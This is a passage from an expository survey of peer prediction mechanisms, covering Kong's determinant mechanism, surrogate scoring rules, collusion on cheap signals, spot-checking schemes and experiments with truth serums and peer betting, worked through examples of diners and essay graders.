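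Shannon's measure contains a logarithm, so it is not a polynomial and no such payment can match it. The second measure contains absolute values, so it is not a polynomial either. But if the principal knows the signs of the Delta matrix, he can replace the absolute values with sums and differences, which is why correlated agreement needs so few tasks in that case.

### The determinant mechanism

Kong (2019), in *Dominantly Truthful Multi-task Peer Prediction with a Constant Number of Tasks*, found a measure that is a polynomial. For questions with *C* possible answers, the mechanism works as follows:

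1. Ana and Ben answer the same questions, at least 2*C* of them, without communicating. Each gets the questions in a separate random order.
2. The principal splits the questions into two groups of at least *C* each.
3. For each group, he makes a table with *C* rows and *C* columns that counts how often each pair of reports occurred.
4. He pays both respondents the product of the two tables' determinants.

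If there are more respondents, each earns the sum of these products over all her peers. With two possible answers, let *a* be the number of restaurants that both Ana and Ben call good, *b* the number that only Ana calls good, *c* the number that only Ben calls good, and *d* the number that both call bad. The determinant is *ad* − *bc*.

The smallest version for our diners uses four restaurants in two pairs. If each diner rates one restaurant in a pair "good" and the other "bad", the determinant for that pair is 1 when they agree and −1 when they disagree. Otherwise it is 0. For honest diners, the determinant is 1 with probability 0.109 and −1 with probability 0.029, so it averages 0.08. The two pairs are independent, so the payment averages 0.08² = 0.0064.

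The principal needs two groups because he wants to pay for the square of the determinant, which is positive even if the respondents have opposite tastes. Squaring the determinant from a single group would reward noise, which is the same problem as before. With one pair of restaurants, honest diners would average 0.14 and coin-tossers 0.25. With two independent groups, the expected product of their determinants equals the product of the expected values.

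Each group needs *C* tasks because a determinant is calculated by adding and subtracting products, each with one entry from every row and column. The entries count tasks, so each product counts the possible lists of *C* tasks with one task from each of its entries. No task can appear twice in a list, because Ana's single answer to it puts it in only one row. With fewer than *C* tasks there are no such lists, so the determinant is always zero. With *C* or more, the tasks in a list are independent of one another, so the expected determinant is the number of possible lists times the determinant of the joint probabilities. For our diners, the determinant of the joint probabilities is 0.68 × 0.08 − 0.12² = 0.04, and two restaurants can be listed in two orders, which gives the 0.08 above.

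### Why misreporting shrinks the determinant

Suppose Ana says "good" with probability *s* after a good meal and *t* after a bad one. Her strategy is itself a table of probabilities, with determinant *s* − *t*. The determinant of a product of tables is the product of their determinants, so her strategy multiplies the 0.04 by *s* − *t*. If Ben is honest, the results are:

| Ana's strategy | *s* − *t* | Determinant | Expected payment |
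|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 1 | 0.04 | 0.0064 |
| Calls half of her bad meals good | 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.0016 |
| Always says "good" | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Swaps the labels | −1 | −0.04 | 0.0064 |

The absolute value of a strategy's determinant is at most 1, however many possible answers there are. Each row of the strategy table contains probabilities that add up to 1, so if we draw the row as an arrow, its length is at most 1. The absolute value of the determinant is the volume of the box that these arrows span, which cannot exceed the product of their lengths. This volume equals 1 only if the strategy is honest or a relabeling.

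Ben's strategy multiplies the determinant by a factor that Ana cannot change, so honesty is her best strategy whatever he does. No combination of strategies pays either of them more than they earn when both are honest. The principal does not need to know the prior, and the respondents do not need to share one.

The determinant can also be pictured as an area. If we plot the probability that both diners say "good" against the probability that only Ana does, the points she can reach as *s* and *t* vary between 0 and 1 fill a parallelogram with area 0.04. If she first calls half of her bad meals good, further changes can reach only a smaller parallelogram inside the first, with area 0.02. *More Dominantly Truthful Multi-task Peer Prediction with a Finite Number of Tasks* generalizes this area to *volume mutual information*, which can weight some regions more than others. If this measure is still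 a polynomial, the principal can estimate it from finitely many tasks. One purpose of the extension is to find payments that reward effort better than the determinant does.

Such payments are badly needed because, with four restaurants, honest diners receive a nonzero payment less than 2% of the time, and a third of those payments are negative. If concentrating on four meals costs Ana 40 cents, the principal must multiply the payments by more than 62.5 to cover this, so Ana occasionally has to pay the principal over $60.

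The determinant can also be zero when the signals are related, as in the example with good, poor and awful meals. There are three possible answers but only two kinds of restaurant, so the three-by-three table of joint probabilities mixes only two patterns, and its determinant is zero. The diners would therefore score zero on average whether or not they were honest.

### Strategies that span all the tasks

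Kong's proof assumes that each respondent treats every task in the same way. *Joint-task truthfulness of the DMI mechanism* (Frongillo, 2026) covers the case where respondents see all their signals before they report any of them. The theorem states that if all of Ana's peers treat every task in the same way, no strategy pays her more than honesty, even one in which each report depends on all her signals. Honesty is therefore still an equilibrium.

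The four-restaurant case shows why. If Ana's two meals in a pair were equally good, Ben is equally likely to praise either restaurant, and the determinant averages zero whatever she says. If one was good and the other bad, honest reports give an average of 0.85 − 0.60 = 0.25 and reversed reports give −0.25. Since the principal multiplies the results for the two pairs, she does best by being honest about both or reversing both. With three or more answers there are more ties, because she can relabel the answers differently in the two groups without losing anything, as long as both relabelings take an even number of swaps or both take an odd number.

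However, dominant and informed truthfulness both fail if peers can use such strategies too. Suppose Ben reports "good, bad, good, bad" whatever he ate. Ana averages zero if she is honest but earns 1 for certain if she gives the same list. Two diners who do this earn 1 each without tasting anything, compared with 0.0064 for honesty. As under correlated agreement, shuffling the questions does not prevent this if the diners can see the restaurants' names.

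The equilibrium result also depends on Ana having no more possible signals than answers. Frongillo notes that the mechanism is generally not truthful when respondents observe a number and must round it to one of a few answers. Suppose Ana liked both meals in each pair, but one clearly more than the other. The determinant is zero if she calls both good, but positive on average if she calls the worse one bad, because Ben is more likely to have preferred the same restaurant.

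### The fewest possible tasks

In the 2026 paper, Kong proves that no mechanism with the same guarantee can use fewer tasks. The result covers every payment rule that meets two conditions whatever the joint probabilities are: independent reports earn zero on average, and a respondent whose peer is honest cannot gain by applying any one reporting strategy to all her tasks. If both respondents choose among *n* answers, such a rule needs at least 2*n* tasks unless its average payment is always zero, and 2*n* are enough. Two people who rate films from one to five stars must therefore rate at least ten films.

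If one respondent has more possible answers than the other, her expected payment must be zero, however many tasks there are. Kong first shows that this is true if one of her answers is never used:

1. Suppose Ana never uses the answer "awful". If she now chose it at random for a tenth of her "poor" meals, anyone could undo the change by merging the two answers. The expected payment must therefore stay the same.
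2. Now move a little probability between "poor" and "awful" for the cases where Ben says "good". Merging still restores the original table, and merging cannot raise the payment, so the move cannot have lowered it. The same is true of a move in the opposite direction, so the slope of the payment at this point is zero.
3. A polynomial's slope cannot jump, so it remains zero as the tenth shrinks to nothing. The same holds for each answer Ana does use, which means that moving probability from one of these to another does not change the payment.
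4. Move all of it to a single answer. Ana's reports are now independent of Ben's and earn zero, so they must have earned zero from the start.

Suppose Ana gives one to five stars and Ben says yes or no. At best, Ana can predict Ben's answer exactly from her signal. She then needs only two of her five answers, so she earns zero. Every other case is this one with an altered signal, and altering a signal cannot raise her payment, so she never earns more than zero. The principal can still reward Ben, who has fewer possible answers.

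Kong also shows that when both sets of answers are the same size, the expected payment must be the squared determinant times another polynomial. So in the example with awful meals, every such mechanism pays our diners zero on average. Kong developed parts of the proof with GPT-5.5 and checked the main theorems in Lean, a proof checker.

The principal can avoid these limits if he accepts a weaker guarantee. Kong describes a payment that uses four tasks and has an expected value equal to the sum of the squared entries of the Delta matrix. It works for any number of answers, and its expected value is positive whenever the signals are related. But it protects only against relabeling, ignoring the signal, and mixtures of the two. In the example with awful meals, Ana could raise her expected payment by 29% by calling her awful meals "poor".

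### Steadier payments and fewer questions

In *Sample Complexity of Peer Prediction*, Aznag, Bowers and colleagues (2026) ask which information measures can be estimated without bias from a given number of tasks. They consider only measures that neither respondent can raise by altering her reports. With three or fewer tasks, the only such measure is always zero. With four or five tasks and two possible answers, the only other one is the squared determinant, apart from changes of scale. With six tasks there are more, including one that pays extra when one answer is more common than the other. On the same scale, it would pay our diners 72% more than the squared determinant.

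They also improve Kong's payment, which depends on how the principal happens to split the tasks. Averaging it over every possible order gives the estimator with the least spread. For four restaurants and two answers, on a scale where the highest possible average is 1, it pays

- 8/3 if the diners agree on "good" twice and on "bad" twice, or if each is the only one to say "good" twice
- −4/3 if each of the four possible pairs of reports occurs once
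- 0 otherwise.

Our diners earn 0.0256 on average, the same as under Kong's version multiplied by four, but the variance is 44% lower.

The principal can also stop asking for reports as soon as he has enough to determine the payment. For example, if the first three pairs of reports are identical, the payment will be zero whatever the fourth pair is, so he doesn't need to ask for it. If he stops in every such case, the average number of tasks is at most 3.75.

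More measures are possible if the number of tasks can vary more widely. In one design, the principal keeps asking questions until Ana repeats her first answer. She gains a dollar if Ben's reports on the first and last tasks match, and loses a dollar if his reports on the first two tasks match. Her average payment is the amount by which her signal improves a quadratic forecast of Ben's report. This is 0.70 − 0.68 = 0.02 for our diners, and it is positive whenever her signal is informative about his report, even if Ana and Ben have different numbers of possible answers. If Ana has *n* possible answers, she needs *n* + 1 tasks on average, but there is no upper limit on how many she might need.

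A faster version needs only three tasks on average, but its payment grows with the number of questions. Aznag and colleagues point out that Ana could increase her pay by avoiding her first answer for as long as she is willing to continue. The slower version does not have this problem, though they say other strategies spanning several tasks might defeat it.

### Correcting for a peer's errors

In *Surrogate Scoring Rules*, Liu, Wang and Chen (2020) ask forecasters for probabilities on yes-or-no questions that have a true answer nobody can see. They try to give each forecaster the score she would have received if the truth had come out.

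Suppose our diners forecast whether the restaurant is well run. An honest diner says 0.9 after a good meal and 0.4 after a bad one. The principal converts Ben's forecast to a "yes" or "no" by drawing "yes" with the probability he stated. This draw is "yes" with probability 0.85 if the restaurant is well run and 0.60 if it is not. If the principal scored Ana's forecast directly against this draw, she would not report her true belief. After a good meal, she believes the restaurant is well run with probability 0.9, but she expects a "yes" with probability 0.9 × 0.85 + 0.1 × 0.60 = 0.825.

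*Surrogate scoring rules* remove this bias. Let *S*₁ and *S*₀ be Ana's scores under any proper rule if the truth is "yes" or "no". Let *e*₁ be the probability that the draw is wrong when the truth is "yes", and *e*₀ the probability that it is wrong when the truth is "no". Ana receives

- [(1 − *e*₀)*S*₁ − *e*₁*S*₀]/(1 − *e*₁ − *e*₀) if the draw is "yes"
- [(1 − *e*₁)*S*₀ − *e*₀*S*₁]/(1 − *e*₁ − *e*₀) if it is "no".

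With *e*₁ = 0.15 and *e*₀ = 0.60, these are 1.6*S*₁ − 0.6*S*₀ and 3.4*S*₀ − 2.4*S*₁. If the restaurant is well run, the average is 0.85 × (1.6*S*₁ − 0.6*S*₀) + 0.15 × (3.4*S*₀ − 2.4*S*₁) = *S*₁. If it is badly run, the same calculation gives *S*₀, so in both cases Ana receives her true score on average.

The principal estimates the error rates from how often people agree. Over many restaurants, he counts how often one diner's draw is "yes", how often two diners' draws both are, and how often three diners' draws all are. Let *p* be the share of restaurants that are well run. If the diners' signals are independent once the truth is known, the three frequencies are

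- *p*(1 − *e*₁) + (1 − *p*)*e*₀ = 0.80
- *p*(1 − *e*₁)² + (1 − *p*)*e*₀² = 0.65
- *p*(1 − *e*₁)³ + (1 − *p*)*e*₀³ = 0.5345

These equations have two solutions. The true one has *p* = 0.8. In the other, 20% of restaurants are well run, and diners say "yes" more often about the badly run ones. The principal can choose between them if he knows whether more than half of the restaurants are well run. Liu and colleagues prove that agreement among four or more diners would add no information.

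With enough tasks and respondents, honesty is a dominant strategy under suitable scoring rules, as long as the peers' reports carry some information about the truth. The number needed depends on how informative the reports are. To solve the equations, the principal must divide by the second frequency minus the square of the first, which is only 0.65 − 0.64 = 0.01 for our diners. With three diners at each of 100 restaurants, the standard error of this difference would be about 0.05, so he would need thousands of restaurants.

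Real forecasters may be easier to score. Liu and colleagues tested the method on 14 existing sets of forecasts and judgments, each covering 50 to 122 questions with known answers. They compared each person's surrogate score with her true score under the quadratic and logarithmic rules. The correlation was above 0.8 in nine of the 14 sets, compared with at most six for proxy scoring, at most two for the determinant mechanism, and none for correlated agreement or the peer truth serum. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is unfair to mechanisms that were not designed to measure accuracy. It also does not test incentives, because none of these scores determined what the forecasters were paid.

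## What if respondents can agree on something easier than the question?

The guarantees so far assume that each respondent observes one thing about each task, but a student grading an essay can observe several. She can follow the argument, which takes time, or glance at the length and spelling, which takes almost none. Length and spelling are *cheap signals*, features that respondents can agree on without doing the work asked of them.

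### When spelling pays better than reading

*Eliciting Expertise without Verification* (Kong and Schoenebeck, 2018) describes ten students who grade an essay. Half of all essays are good. Of these, 80% are well written, while 80% of the bad essays are badly written. Half of the essays are long, whatever their quality. A student who reads for the argument judges the quality correctly 70% of the time. One who looks only at the writing judges it correctly 90% of the time, and every student judges the length correctly.

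Suppose the principal uses Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule, so a student gains a dollar for matching a peer on a shared essay and loses one for matching on different essays. If all students base their "good" or "bad" on the same feature, they can expect:

| Basis of the grade | Match on the same essay | Match on different essays | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argument | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.08 |
| Writing | 0.82 | 0.50 | 0.32 |
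| Length | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| None, always "good" | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |

The rule makes uninformative answers worthless, as intended, but it pays four times as much for checking the writing as for reading for the argument. Larger payments do not help, because they raise every row by the same proportion.

Honesty is not even an equilibrium here. If everyone else grades the argument, a student who grades the writing earns 0.096 instead of 0.08, because her verdict matches the essay's true quality 74% of the time. Even a student who has found a weak argument in a well-written essay thinks there is a 52% chance that another careful reader will praise it.

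The principal still wants careful readers, because their errors are independent and cancel out. The majority of nine careful readers is right about the quality 90% of the time. Nine students who check the writing are right only 80% of the time, and adding more students does not help.

The determinant mechanism has a stronger guarantee, but it still pays 16 times as much for agreement on the writing as for agreement on the argument. The guarantee doesn't apply here because its proof covers only altered versions of a single signal, and a verdict on the writing is a different signal from a verdict on the argument.

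### Why the principal cannot tell the signals apart

Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, prove that this problem affects a broad class of mechanisms. They call a mechanism *universal* if the principal can run it without knowing how the signals are distributed, and with any number of respondents from three upward. In their model, each respondent can observe an expensive signal, which the principal wants and which costs her effort *c*, and a cheap one, which is free. The simplest case of their proof has three steps:

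1. Take any distribution of signals for which honesty is an equilibrium, and let both the expensive and the cheap signal follow it.
2. The principal sees only the reports, so he pays the same average amount whichever signal the respondents use.
3. Respondents who all report the cheap signal save *c*, so each of them is better off than if all had been honest.

Every universal mechanism therefore has some situation in which all respondents prefer to agree on the easier signal. The theorem does not show how common such situations are. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2020) argue in *Incentivizing Evaluation with Peer Prediction and Limited Access to Ground Truth* that even if a large class never settles on one superficial feature, students who combine several such features could still arrive at similar grades.

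### Checks with flat pay and checks with peer scoring

In practice a principal can usually verify a few reports. Suppose a teaching assistant, who is always right, grades a random share *p* of the essays. On these, each student gains a dollar for matching the assistant's grade and loses one for matching the assistant's grade on a different essay. For the remaining essays, the principal can either pay a flat fee or use Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule. Gao and colleagues show that peer scoring can require more checks than the flat fee, even though it uses more information.

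Suppose the easier signal is an essay's length, and reading an essay takes effort worth one cent to a student. On a checked essay, a student who reads earns 0.70 − 0.50 = 0.20 dollars on average, and one who grades by length earns nothing. If pay for unchecked essays is flat and the assistant checks a fraction *p* of all essays, reading is worthwhile when 0.20*p* is more than 0.01, so the assistant must check more than 5% of them. Each student then does best to read, whatever the others do.

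Under peer scoring, if the assistant checks a share *p* of the essays, students who all read earn 0.20*p* + 0.08(1 − *p*) − 0.01 each, while students who all grade by length earn 0.50(1 − *p*). Reading pays more only if the assistant checks over 69% of the essays. The principal could also try to make the agreement on length unstable, so that a student gains by reading even when her classmates don't. This requires checking even more essays, 73%, because a lone reader gives up the 0.50 that her classmates earn on each unchecked essay. If the principal shrinks the peer payments, the required share falls toward 5% but stays above it.

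Gao and colleagues prove that flat pay never needs more checks than peer scoring if the peer scoring meets one condition. When effort is no burden and no answers are checked, agreeing on the easy signal must be an equilibrium that pays everyone at least as much as honesty does. They show that this condition holds for all the universal mechanisms they knew of, including correlated agreement, square-root agreement and the robust Bayesian truth serum, if all respondents observe the same easy signal and each of its values is equally likely.

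The comparison also depends on what the principal requires. Gao and colleagues require that no other equilibrium under peer scoring be better for anyone than honesty. If the principal only needs honesty to be an equilibrium, peer scoring requires no checks in the length example, because a student who expects the others to read keeps 0.07 by reading and earns nothing by grading on length. The case against peer scoring is therefore strong only if students expect their classmates to grade on length instead of reading.

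An easier signal draws students away from reading only if they also agree on it closely. If students could judge a superficial feature correctly only 65% of the time, agreeing on it would pay 0.045, less than the 0.07 that readers keep, and peer scoring would favor reading even without checks.

Finally, Gao and colleagues assume that someone who knows she will be checked prefers to do the work. In Kong and Schoenebeck's example, this holds if the shortcut is to judge an essay by its length, but not if it is to judge only the writing. A student who judges only the writing earns 0.24 per essay when her grades are checked against the assistant's, while a careful reader earns 0.20, so even checking every essay would not make her read carefully.

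Their analysis counts only checks and treats the payments as free, which suits grades or points better than money. They also fix the chance of a check in advance. In later work with two possible signals, Zarkoob, Fu and Leyton-Brown let that chance depend on the reports, which might catch lazy agreement with fewer checks.

### Extending a few checks through chains of graders

If the principal checks a fixed share of the work, the number of checks grows with the class. He can check less often and pay more for each checked answer, but Goel and Faltings (2018), in *Deep Bayesian Trust*, object that the payments may become impractically large. They compare this to public transport, where rare ticket inspections require very high fines.

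De Alfaro and colleagues avoid this with a hierarchy. The instructor checks only the top layer of students, and each layer serves as the standard for the one below, so the instructor's work stays limited however large the class is. The instructor's checks give the top students a reason to read, which gives the next layer a reason to read, and so on. Students must know which layer they are in. Goel and Faltings add that the arrangement is unfair because lower layers face less accurate graders.

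Their own mechanism corrects for the accuracy of each grader. Suppose that, on essays the assistant has graded, Ana judges 70% of the good ones and 70% of the bad ones correctly. Her score is the sum of these two rates minus one, 0.4. Ana and Ben then grade a new set of essays. When Ana calls one good, it is good with probability 0.7. Let *x* be the chance that Ben says "good" about a good essay and *y* the chance that he says it about a bad one. If Ben praises 66% of the essays that Ana praised and 34% of the others, then

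- 0.7*x* + 0.3*y* = 0.66
- 0.3*x* + 0.7*y* = 0.34

The solution is *x* = 0.9 and *y* = 0.1, so Ben is right 90% of the time and his score is 0.8. The principal can now use Ben's answers to score others. If Ana had ignored the essays, her verdicts would carry no information about their quality, so the principal would not use them to score anyone.

With enough shared tasks, honesty is each respondent's best strategy whatever the others do, as long as she treats all tasks alike. Faltings writes that even a single spot check can be enough. In Goel and Faltings's simulations, 30 checked tasks given to five workers started a chain that reached 780 people.

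This method has a serious gap when respondents can agree on something easier than the question. Its equations assume that once we know an essay's quality, Ana's verdict tells us nothing more about Ben's. Ana and Ben violate this assumption if they both grade the writing. Ana is then right about the quality 74% of the time, and Ben praises 82% of the essays she praised and 18% of the others. The principal would calculate that Ben recognizes 117% of good essays and give him a score of 1.33, while an honest reader in his place would score 0.4. The principal would notice that 117% is impossible, but a weaker shared bias could raise Ben's score without making his apparent accuracy exceed 100%. Goel and Faltings's simulations could not reveal this problem because they drew each worker's errors independently.

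### Paying only for what cheap signals leave out

Kong and Schoenebeck also ask for the signals that take little effort to get, and pay separately for what each further level of work adds. They assume that people who know more can predict what people who know less will say. For example, most Americans would guess that Florida is the state closest to Africa. Someone who knows that it is Maine also knows that most people would guess Florida, so she can report both answers. Simple agreement would instead give her a reason to report only Florida.

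Students grading essays report on the length, the writing and the argument. To score the verdicts on the argument, the principal applies Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule only to essays that a peer has described as similar in length and writing. If the other students are careful, a reader earns 0.062 for her verdict on the argument, while a student who submits her verdict on the writing in its place earns 0.035. Without the restriction, that student would earn more than the reader.

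In a version based on Shannon's mutual information, reading for the argument adds little that a student can be paid for. A student who has read for the argument shares 0.9305 units of information with an equally careful peer. One who has observed only the length and the writing shares 0.9190, or 99% as much. Beyond what the peer's observations of length and writing reveal, the first student has 0.0115 units of information about the peer's verdict on the argument, and the second has 0.0041.

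The principal must therefore give that last component a very high weight. Kong and Schoenebeck suppose that two of the ten students need 1, 2 and 5 units of effort to observe the length, the writing and the argument, while the other eight need 1, 4 and 10. The cheapest weights that make the two efficient students read are about 424 for the argument, 0.56 for the writing and almost zero for the length. With these weights, the other eight do best to do nothing. A weight of 424 also magnifies any error in estimating the information, so the principal needs many essays.

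He must also know which easy signals to ask about, or learn them from a very large number of tasks. Kong and Schoenebeck acknowledge that students could still collude on something seemingly irrelevant, such as the third letter of the third word. If that letter comes from the first half of the alphabet in half of the essays, agreeing on which half it comes from pays 0.50 again. Gao and colleagues' theorem still applies to the scheme. A student has a reason to work if she expects the others to do the work that is worthwhile for them, but the scheme does not make honesty the best-paid equilibrium.

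Faltings suggests rewarding more detailed answers and more uncertain tasks when answers cannot be checked. Two reports cannot share more information than either contains, so payments for shared information can be higher when there are more possible answers. The limit is ln 2 = 0.69 with two possible answers and ln 10 = 2.30 with ten. This helps if the easy signals are crude, as when students can see at a glance only whether an essay is long or short. But a word count has hundreds of possible values and everyone can get it exactly right, so agreeing on it could earn more than agreeing on a detailed grade.

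### How much must the work pay?

In the simplest models, including Goel and Faltings's, a respondent either makes an effort and observes her signal or makes none and learns nothing. Gao and colleagues add a signal that she can observe without effort. Kong and Schoenebeck allow several levels of effort, which are harder for some people than for others. In other models, such as the one behind reciprocal scoring, the evidence becomes gradually more precise as effort increases.

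How far the principal must scale up the payments depends on the rule. For a student who would otherwise ignore the essay or grade it by length, and whose peers are honest, the multipliers are:

| Payment rule | Gain from reading | Payment multiplier if reading costs $1 |
|---|---|---|
| Dasgupta and Ghosh | 0.08 | 12.5 |
| Flat pay, 5% of essays checked | 0.01 | 100 |
| Goel and Faltings | 0.40 | 2.5 |

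If she can grade the writing instead, multiplying the payments won't give her a reason to read for the argument under any of these rules, because grading the writing costs her less and pays more. Under Kong and Schoenebeck's restricted comparison, reading for the argument pays 0.027 more, so the principal must multiply the payments by 37 for each extra dollar that it costs her.

The principal may not know what the work costs. Lehmann describes a proposal by Papakonstantinou and colleagues to hold an auction before asking for reports and use the bids to set payments that cover the cost.

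Money may also be unavailable, for example when authors review one another's conference submissions and care only about getting their own accepted. Many selection rules prevent an author's reviews from affecting her own chances, so she has no reason to criticize her rivals' papers unfairly. Lyon, Lev and Mattei (2026), in *PeerBTS*, point out that she then has no reason to read those papers either. They prove that if reviewers submit only their reviews, no rule that treats them all alike can reward both honesty and effort.

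Their solution is to ask reviewers also to predict how many others will approve each paper, and to award some of the places according to scores from the robust Bayesian truth serum. These places must be open even to authors whose papers the reviews have already selected. Otherwise, an author could praise the paper of a rival who was about to win a place by score, so that the rival was selected on the reviews instead and the score-based place became free. Lyon and colleagues assume that anyone who works to predict the verdicts will also write a good review. But if reviewers judge papers by how famous their authors are, they can predict one another's verdicts without reading the papers.

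## Do the payments make people more honest in experiments?

The guarantees described so far assume that respondents work out their best reply to a payment rule. In some experiments, participants know what each combination of reports pays, or they see their payments as they go and can learn from them. In others, the researchers don't reveal the formula and only tell participants that they will earn the most by being honest. Lehmann calls such a statement the "intimidation method" and observes that it is much better tested than any of the mechanisms. Unlike participants who see the payments, those who trust the statement have no reason to look for a lie that pays more.

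### Players who could see what lying paid

*Trick or Treat* (Gao, Mao and colleagues, 2014) reports the first controlled online experiment on peer prediction. Workers from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, played a Halloween game. In each round, the computer chose one of two houses with equal probability. One house gave out M&M's 20% of the time and the other 70%, and both gave out gummy bears otherwise. Each player secretly received a candy from the chosen house and told a clown which kind it was. The clown set the players' pay by comparing their claims.

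The players knew all the odds and payments, and had to pass a quiz before starting. Groups of three or four stayed together for 20 or 30 rounds. Players could not talk, but they saw a summary of one another's earlier claims.

In the first version, a player earned $1.50 for matching a peer on M&M's and $1.20 for matching on gummy bears. If they didn't match, a player who claimed gummy bears earned 30 cents and one who claimed M&M's earned 10 cents. Honesty was a strict equilibrium. For example, a player with M&M's who expected her peer to be honest would earn 92 cents on average by telling the truth and 67 cents by lying. But players in honest groups averaged 91 cents, while players in groups that always claimed M&M's earned $1.50 each. The share of groups that always claimed M&M's rose from 8% to about 46% over the 20 rounds.

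Gao and colleagues then changed the payments to make such agreements less attractive:

| Payment rule | Honest players earn | Players who all give the same answer earn | Groups in an uninformative agreement at the end | Groups honest at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching on M&M's pays most | $0.91 | $1.50 or $1.20 | 46% on M&M's | 5% |
| Both matches pay the same | $0.98 | $1.50 | 36% on gummy bears | Under 4% |
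| Unanimity is not an equilibrium | $0.90 | $0.80 | Under 5%, three against one | None |
| Unanimity pays very little | $0.50 | $0.15 | Under 2% on M&M's | None |

The last two rules work like the four-diner rule, which paid nothing when everyone agreed. These two rules stopped most groups from coordinating but did not make them honest. Under the third rule, more than half of the players chose their claims almost at random.

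For comparison, 411 people played alone for a flat 90 cents per round. Two-thirds of them told the truth in all 20 rounds, although they had nothing to gain from it. Under the four peer prediction rules, in the versions for which Gao and colleagues give a figure, at most about a fifth of players told the truth in every round.

Some features of the experiment favored flat pay. Telling the truth took no effort, because the candy appeared on the screen. The players with flat pay also didn't see anyone else's claims, so the groups differed in what they saw as well as how they were paid. Faltings, Pu and colleagues (2014), in *Incentives to Counter Bias in Human Computation*, object that a game repeated with the same partners differs greatly from normal online work. Gao and colleagues accept that peer prediction may do better when honesty takes much more effort than scheming, and they suggest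 reshuffling the groups after every round. Still, their experiment shows that strangers who understand the payments can find a more profitable equilibrium than truth-telling without talking to each other.

### When an informed answer takes work

Results have been better for peer betting, in which respondents bet at a fixed price on how many others will answer as they do. Baillon, Peker and van der Zee (2025), in *Peer betting to elicit unverifiable information*, tested it on 210 students. Each student saw ten pairs of boxes containing yellow and blue balls and guessed which box in each pair a virtual coin flip had selected. Students could see one ball drawn from the selected box if they first counted the zeros in a grid of ones and zeros.

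One group received a flat £3.25. A second group also gained 20 pence for each right guess and lost 20 pence for each wrong one. In the third group, the gain or loss depended on what the other participants picked. For example, if a box had a price of 60 and 82% of the others picked it, everyone who picked it gained 22 pence and everyone who picked the other box lost 22 pence. The researchers explained these payments in full and never said that honesty was the best strategy.

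Peer betting raised the share of tasks on which students did the counting by 14 to 16 percentage points compared with flat pay. Paying for correct guesses raised it by 23 points, so the bets had about two-thirds of the effect of checking answers against the truth. In all three groups, students who had seen a ball usually guessed accordingly, and nobody had a reason to lie, so the study is evidence about effort. Unlike the Halloween players, the students could not watch one another's picks and drift toward an agreement.

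A second study covered behavior that people might want to hide. In October and November 2020, students in the UK answered eight true-or-false questions about breaches of Covid-19 guidance, such as sharing an elevator in the past week. Those in the betting group won money if their answer was more common than in the previous week's survey. Each group had about 50 people. In the first week, those who bet were 10 to 11 percentage points more likely to admit a breach than those with flat pay, and in the second week they were 8 to 9 points more likely. Another group had flat pay but also saw the previous week's figures. Its answers did not differ significantly from those of the ordinary flat-pay group, so seeing the figures does not explain the effect.

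The effect disappeared when the questions were about breaches on at least two occasions. Baillon and colleagues suggest that repeated breaches are more uncomfortable to admit because they are harder to blame on others. The betting group took almost three seconds longer per question in the first week but not significantly longer in the second. It is therefore unclear whether the bets made people search their memories or just made them more willing to confess.

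Nobody knows which students had broken the rules, so the study shows only that answers moved in the expected direction. A student who expected admissions to rise could have profited by answering "true" whatever she had done. Baillon and colleagues had a similar worry about questions on three or more occasions, and left them out. Hardly anyone had admitted to those in the first survey, so a few extra admissions would have made "true" a winning bet. Betting on a rise in admissions could also explain part of the effect in the first week, when the prices came from a survey with flat pay. It explains the second week less convincingly, because those prices came from people who had already faced the bets.

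Some evidence also supports the peer truth serum, which pays more for matching on rarer answers. Faltings and colleagues asked Mechanical Turk workers to count the cameras, phones and binoculars in a photograph of a crowd. The correct number was 34. Without a hint, the workers' average answer was off by about 1. When the instructions stated that such pictures showed 60 devices on average, it was off by 5.6. Faltings and colleagues report that bonuses based on the peer truth serum corrected this bias and improved accuracy by up to 80%. However, these bonuses pay less for answers that people expect to be common, so they discourage workers from leaning toward a hint. Because this hint was wrong, that alone could have made the answers more accurate, even if nobody counted more carefully.

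*Incentives for Effort in Crowdsourcing Using the Peer Truth Serum* (Radanovic, Faltings and Jurca, 2016) tested the many-task version of the peer truth serum on peer grading in a real class. According to Lehmann, the researchers explained only its basic features to the students, and grading quality improved slightly but significantly. Timko and colleagues found a similar small improvement in 2023 when online workers reported on themselves. Lehmann says it is unclear whether the participants in either study understood the mechanism.

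### Telling people that honesty pays

Weaver and Prelec tested the Bayesian truth serum with surveys in which a third of the names and terms were invented. Participants said which items they recognized and estimated how many others would claim to recognize them. Anyone who claimed to recognize an invented item was either lying or careless.

The first experiment had 133 participants. The researchers told some of them that an MIT professor had invented a scoring method that rewards honesty, that *Science* had published it, and that the top third of scorers would win $25 each. They told the others that a random third would win $25 and asked them to answer honestly. Within each group, some participants also earned ten cents for every item they claimed to recognize.

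The second experiment, with 117 students, used the same design with two changes. Participants who heard about the scoring method saw after each item what either answer would have paid, and the bonus for claiming to recognize an item was 25 cents. The table shows how many of the invented items people claimed to recognize:

| | No statement | No statement, bonus for claims | Told that honesty pays | Told that honesty pays, bonus for claims |
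|---|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 20% | 42% | 14% | 14% |
| Second experiment | 24% | 55% | 13% | 16% |

The statement almost cancelled the effect of the bonus. Without the bonus, claims to recognize real items fell only from 58% to 57% in the first experiment and from 58% to 54% in the second, so participants did not just become reluctant to recognize anything. In the first experiment, those who heard the statement also spent almost a minute longer on the survey.

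Another experiment compared the truth serum with a signed oath to tell the truth. All 70 participants earned 15 cents for each item they claimed to recognize. Those who signed the oath claimed to recognize 52% of the invented items, while those who heard that honesty paid and saw their scores claimed to recognize 21%.

Hypothetical donations provide a different test, because researchers can compare what people say they would do with what others do when the money is real. Weaver and Prelec had 114 people vote on whether everyone in their group should give $4 to the National Endowment for the Arts, a US agency that funds arts projects. Barrage and Lee had already run a similar experiment with students in a study published in 2010, which Lehmann describes. The shares in favor were:

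| | Real money | Hypothetical | Hypothetical, told that honesty pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaver and Prelec | 44% | 76% | 47% |
| Barrage and Lee | 40% | 81% | 66% |

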